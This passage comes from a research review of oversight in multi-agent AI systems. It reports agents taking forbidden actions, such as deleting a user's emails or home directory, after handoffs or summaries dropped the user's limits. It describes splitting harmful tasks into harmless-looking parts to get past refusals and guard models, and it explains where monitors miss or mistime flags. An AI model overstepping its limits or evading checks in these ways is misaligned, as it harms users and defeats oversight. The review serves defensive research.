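Sun and colleagues also took 64 handoff notes, most of them damaged, and ran each through two executors. Without repair, the executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of the 128 runs. With instructions to check for visible authorisation, the rate fell to 1.6%, or two runs. The notes were unchanged, and 95.3% of them still failed to present the requirement as binding.

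Checking only at the email tool stopped nearly all the harm but repaired none of the handoffs. A company that counted only wrongly sent emails would think the problem was solved. But if another agent later used the same note without the check, it would inherit the damaged requirement. Sun and colleagues did not test such a later agent.

Every task in the experiment had an unresolved obstacle, so an executor that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The 1.6% therefore doesn't show whether the executors could tell a missing approval from a genuine one.

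### Limits that a summary leaves out

Compaction can remove a requirement. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with recent models on long programming tasks. One benchmark gave the agent three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

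This often didn't show in the agents' scores. Among the models that compacted often enough to test, the two with the largest context windows performed almost the same when they compacted earlier. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, whereas the rules exist only in the conversation. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to change about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

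A missing rule does harm only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. The user's next message after compaction told it to continue but approved no deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction to wait (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 where it did not (37%).

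*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening the text from the effect of losing the limits on an agent's authority. Agents never exceeded their authority when they had the full history or a summary that kept the limits, but they did so in 87% of cases when the summary left the limits out. The test used four kinds of task that the paper calls "high-yield", so 87% is probably higher than the typical rate.

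Even a separate checker can lose a limit in this way. If a user tells Claude Code not to push code, or to wait for a review before deploying, the auto-mode classifier blocks matching actions that its default rules would allow. The limit applies until the user lifts it, even if Claude decides that a condition has been met. But Anthropic warns that the software does not store these limits as rules. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so it can lose a limit if compaction removes the message that stated it. For a guarantee, Anthropic tells users to add a deny rule, which blocks the action in every permission mode. A deny rule suits an unconditional ban better than a condition like the manager's, because someone has to remove the rule once the draft has been approved.

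Tracking untrusted text does not solve this either, because when a requirement is missing, there is no text to label. *Governance Decay* (2026) points out that systems for controlling untrusted data are not designed to preserve trusted requirements when a model rewrites them. It also shows that an attacker may try to make a summary omit a legitimate requirement.

### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

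A task can also be harmful only as a whole. The complaints company might have good reasons to list its customers' phone numbers and to send files to an outside supplier. If one agent makes the list and another sends it to someone who should not have it, each brief may look routine, and a checker that reads one brief at a time has no evidence of the leak.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks, first whole and then in parts. The agents carried no memory of the conversation from one part to the next. Six of them refused 88–96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks came in parts, those six refused at least one part in only 5.5–16.6% of cases and fully completed 43–68% of the tasks. Three guard models, reading each part alone, classed about 97% of the parts as harmless.

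The parts in this test came from a malicious user rather than an orchestrator, but subagents that start with a fresh context are in much the same position as the tested agents. The high refusal rate for whole tasks suggests that a subagent might refuse more often if it knew the overall goal, provided that someone in the system had stated that goal.

A monitor that reads the whole sequence could recognise such a task, but it must also flag it at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) marks a "harm window" in each harmful run. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the harmful goal. A flag after the window is too late, because nobody can recall data that has already left, while an earlier one may interrupt a user who has done nothing wrong or an agent that was about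 to refuse.

The table compares four monitors built on the same model, Gemma 4. Each percentage comes from the best setting that flagged no more than 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor read and judged | Divided tasks flagged | First flag inside the harm window | Planted instructions flagged |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation, judging what the tasks were for | 95.6% | 16.6% | No setting met the limit |
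| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Selected quotations from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

Reading the sequence clearly helped, but the monitor that saw one message did much better than the guard models in the test by Kothamasu and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Kothamasu and colleagues designed each part to look harmless on its own, while some steps in the other benchmark were openly harmful, such as drafting a message to steal passwords. The monitor also read the agent's response, which can reveal more than the request.

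Most of the badly timed flags on divided tasks came too early. The monitor that judged the tasks' purpose often flagged the user's message just before the agent acted, so its 16.6% overstates the fault. Pramod and colleagues found that starting the window four messages earlier raised the share of well-timed flags by 14–27 percentage points. Refusals were a more serious problem. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of the runs in which it declined at the first harmful step.

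The table somewhat overstates the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose each monitor's setting after seeing the results. Fixing the setting in advance lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average. A single model wrote all the agents' replies and the simulated tool outputs. Each monitor followed one conversation with one agent, so in a system with subagents, the company would first have to join several conversations into one sequence.

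### Handoffs without text

Some experimental systems pass a model's internal states between agents instead of text. These states are numbers that the model computes and stores for each token it processes, then uses to write its answer. A second model can reuse them instead of processing the text again, which saves time. If the two models differ, a converter translates the numbers into a form the second model can use.

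A scanner at such a handoff has no text to read, and the receiving model's own training may not protect it either. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. When it read the content itself, it obeyed a planted instruction in 0.4% of cases. When a smaller model without that training read the content for it, the rate was 26–30% with the four default converters and as high as 44.2% with another. With one converter the rate was only 1.9%, but on a second set of attacks the same converter raised it from 2.1% to 20.1%.

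Conversion errors cannot explain most of this. Baser and colleagues also had the untrained version of the same 8B model read the content, which required no conversion. The protected model still obeyed 31.9% of the time, close to the untrained model's 34.7%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from how the model reads untrusted text, and it is lost when another model does the reading.

The test used small models and fixed attacks, and the commercial agent products discussed so far pass text instead. A company that adopts this kind of handoff should scan the content before the subagent reads it, or have the protected agent reread it and give up the saving. Baser and colleagues built a defence that corrects the converted states. In tests where an attacker replaced the first model with one that does not refuse harmful requests, the defence brought the attack success rate to within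 4.5 points of the receiving model's normal rate. However, an attacker who retrained the first model to get past the defence still succeeded.

### Going back to the original request

The simplest remedy for a dropped requirement is to give the checker the user's request. In their MasDrift study of office tasks, Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI Codex user asked for a clean-up of one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. Comparing the deletion with the original request would have given a checker good reason to stop it, whatever the subagent's brief contained.

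Their version of this remedy checks tool calls against rules drawn from the request, instead of attaching the request to each handoff. Each rule states what a tool may be used on and whether the user has authorised that use now, only after approval, or not at all. If a call doesn't fit its rule, the system refuses it or asks the user to confirm.

Agents completed more tasks with this design than when they passed the rules from one agent to the next. The design blocked at most 3.5% of the tool calls that the tasks needed, compared with up to 54.5%, and increased token use by 7–19%, compared with 16–42%.

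The study also has some evidence for showing the request to the agents themselves. In networks of peers, where an agent could receive the request directly, agents took unauthorised actions in 0.7% of tasks, compared with 11.7% in hierarchies. But the peers completed fewer tasks, 86.1% compared with 97.1%. In the hierarchies, more than 70% of the losses occurred at the first handoff, even with three levels of supervisors. If a company can compare only one brief with the request, it should probably choose the first brief.

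The user's limits never changed during a task. In the main runs, the system automatically approved every request for confirmation, so the study did not test how real users would respond. Checking the user's original request would also not reveal a divided task if a malicious user had sent each part separately.

### Keeping requirements in a separate record

If a handoff check has a list of requirements to compare the brief with, it can detect that the manager's condition is missing. It couldn't detect this from the brief alone.

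Wang and colleagues tested a tool that picks out the user's requirements, stores them apart from the summary and adds them back after compaction. It preserved more than 90% of the requirements in each of three settings, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary summarisers they tested. Asking a summariser to look out for requirements helped much less, preserving fewer than 40% in long chat histories, where the tool preserved 90.3%.

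A record that mentions a requirement also has to specify what the requirement forbids. When Sun and colleagues restored only the label marking an obstacle as a reason to stop, forbidden actions fell from 81.2% to zero. Restoring only the description of what was missing left them at 73.4%. So the record for the email agent should specify that the agent must not send the summary before the manager approves the draft, because a note that approval is pending might not be enough.

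An agent can break a limit even after being reminded of it. In the inbox test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the limit after compaction. Ordinary code should therefore enforce the recorded limits for actions that cannot be undone. The record can also be wrong from the start, as the tests of signed requirement lists showed.

### A monitor for the whole system

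A monitor that sees every agent's messages and actions could in principle catch both dropped requirements and divided tasks. MAS-Guard, which gives each agent a written charter, comes closest to this among the tested defences. It can use the preceding history to judge an event, then allow or block the event, ask the user, or give the agent feedback so that it can correct itself. With all its checks switched on, the attack success rate fell from 27.1% to 4.8% for agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra, but was still 8.8% with Grok-4.3.

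Those results are not evidence about the problems in this section, because none of the six benchmarks was built to test harmless-looking parts or requirements that fade without an attacker. The benchmarks cover planted instructions, compromised agents, leaks, unsafe tool use and attacks that waste computation. A charter also describes an agent's permanent role, so the condition the manager attached to this week's summary would have to come from the request.

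Kachuee and colleagues call an agent opaque if the company using it can see only its inputs and outputs, as with another company's service. MAS-Guard can check those messages, but it cannot detect or undo what the agent does internally. It also relies on the software coordinating the agents to be trustworthy and to let the monitor intercept every message.

### The cost of showing a checker everything

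Rereading the whole history at each step greatly increases the number of tokens a checker reads. If each of the twelve points in the complaints example adds 1,000 tokens, a checker that reads only the new text reads 12,000 tokens in all, while one that rereads everything each time reads 78,000. Storing earlier processing for reuse reduces the computation but not the number of tokens in the checker's context. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that showing all intermediate work to every later agent could reduce changes of meaning between agents, but rejects the idea because it would add too many tokens.

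The complaints also contain customers' names and contact details. If the checker is an outside service, sending it the whole history discloses all of them to another company, even though the leak this is meant to prevent might never happen. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a more private method that never reads prompts or content. It records which kinds of tool and action an agent uses for a delegated task, and compares them with what the user authorised. This could detect that an agent asked only to summarise sales figures had begun sending messages, but not that the email agent had skipped the manager's approval if the record showed only that emailing was allowed.

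A wider view can also mislead the checker by exposing it to planted text, which Claude Code keeps from its classifier. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, the monitor given selected quotations caught nearly as many divided tasks as the monitors that read everything, and its timing was better. But another model had to read the full conversation to choose the quotations, so this approach neither saves tokens nor protects privacy unless that model runs inside the company.

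### Finding the smallest sufficient view

To find out how much a checker needs, researchers could run the same tasks through the same agents and change only what the checker receives:

- the handoff message alone
- the message and the user's original request
- the message, the request and a separate record of requirements
- selected quotations from the whole chain
- the complete history
- a record of tools and actions without their content

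The tasks should include some in which agents drop or weaken requirements on their own, and some in which a harmful goal is spread across several subagents. Each needs a similar but harmless task for comparison. A task with a missing approval should be matched with one in which the user did give approval later, and a divided harmful task with similar steps that serve a legitimate goal.

The main measure should be the share of harmful runs that the checker stops after the first harmful commitment and before the harm is done. The researchers should also report how much harmless work the checker interrupts, how many tokens it reads and how much personal data it receives. They should let attackers adapt to each version, and test the checks both at handoffs and at the final action.

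If a checker that saw only the request and the record of requirements prevented nearly as many violations as one that saw the complete history, a company would have little reason to show it more for that purpose. If checking the request and the record at the final action worked equally well, the company could skip the checks at handoffs. For divided tasks, the checker may still need to see the whole sequence, and the results would show whether selected quotations are enough. For handoffs through internal states, the researchers should compare scanning the content before the subagent reads it with a second reading by the protected agent, because neither depends on finding text in the handoff.
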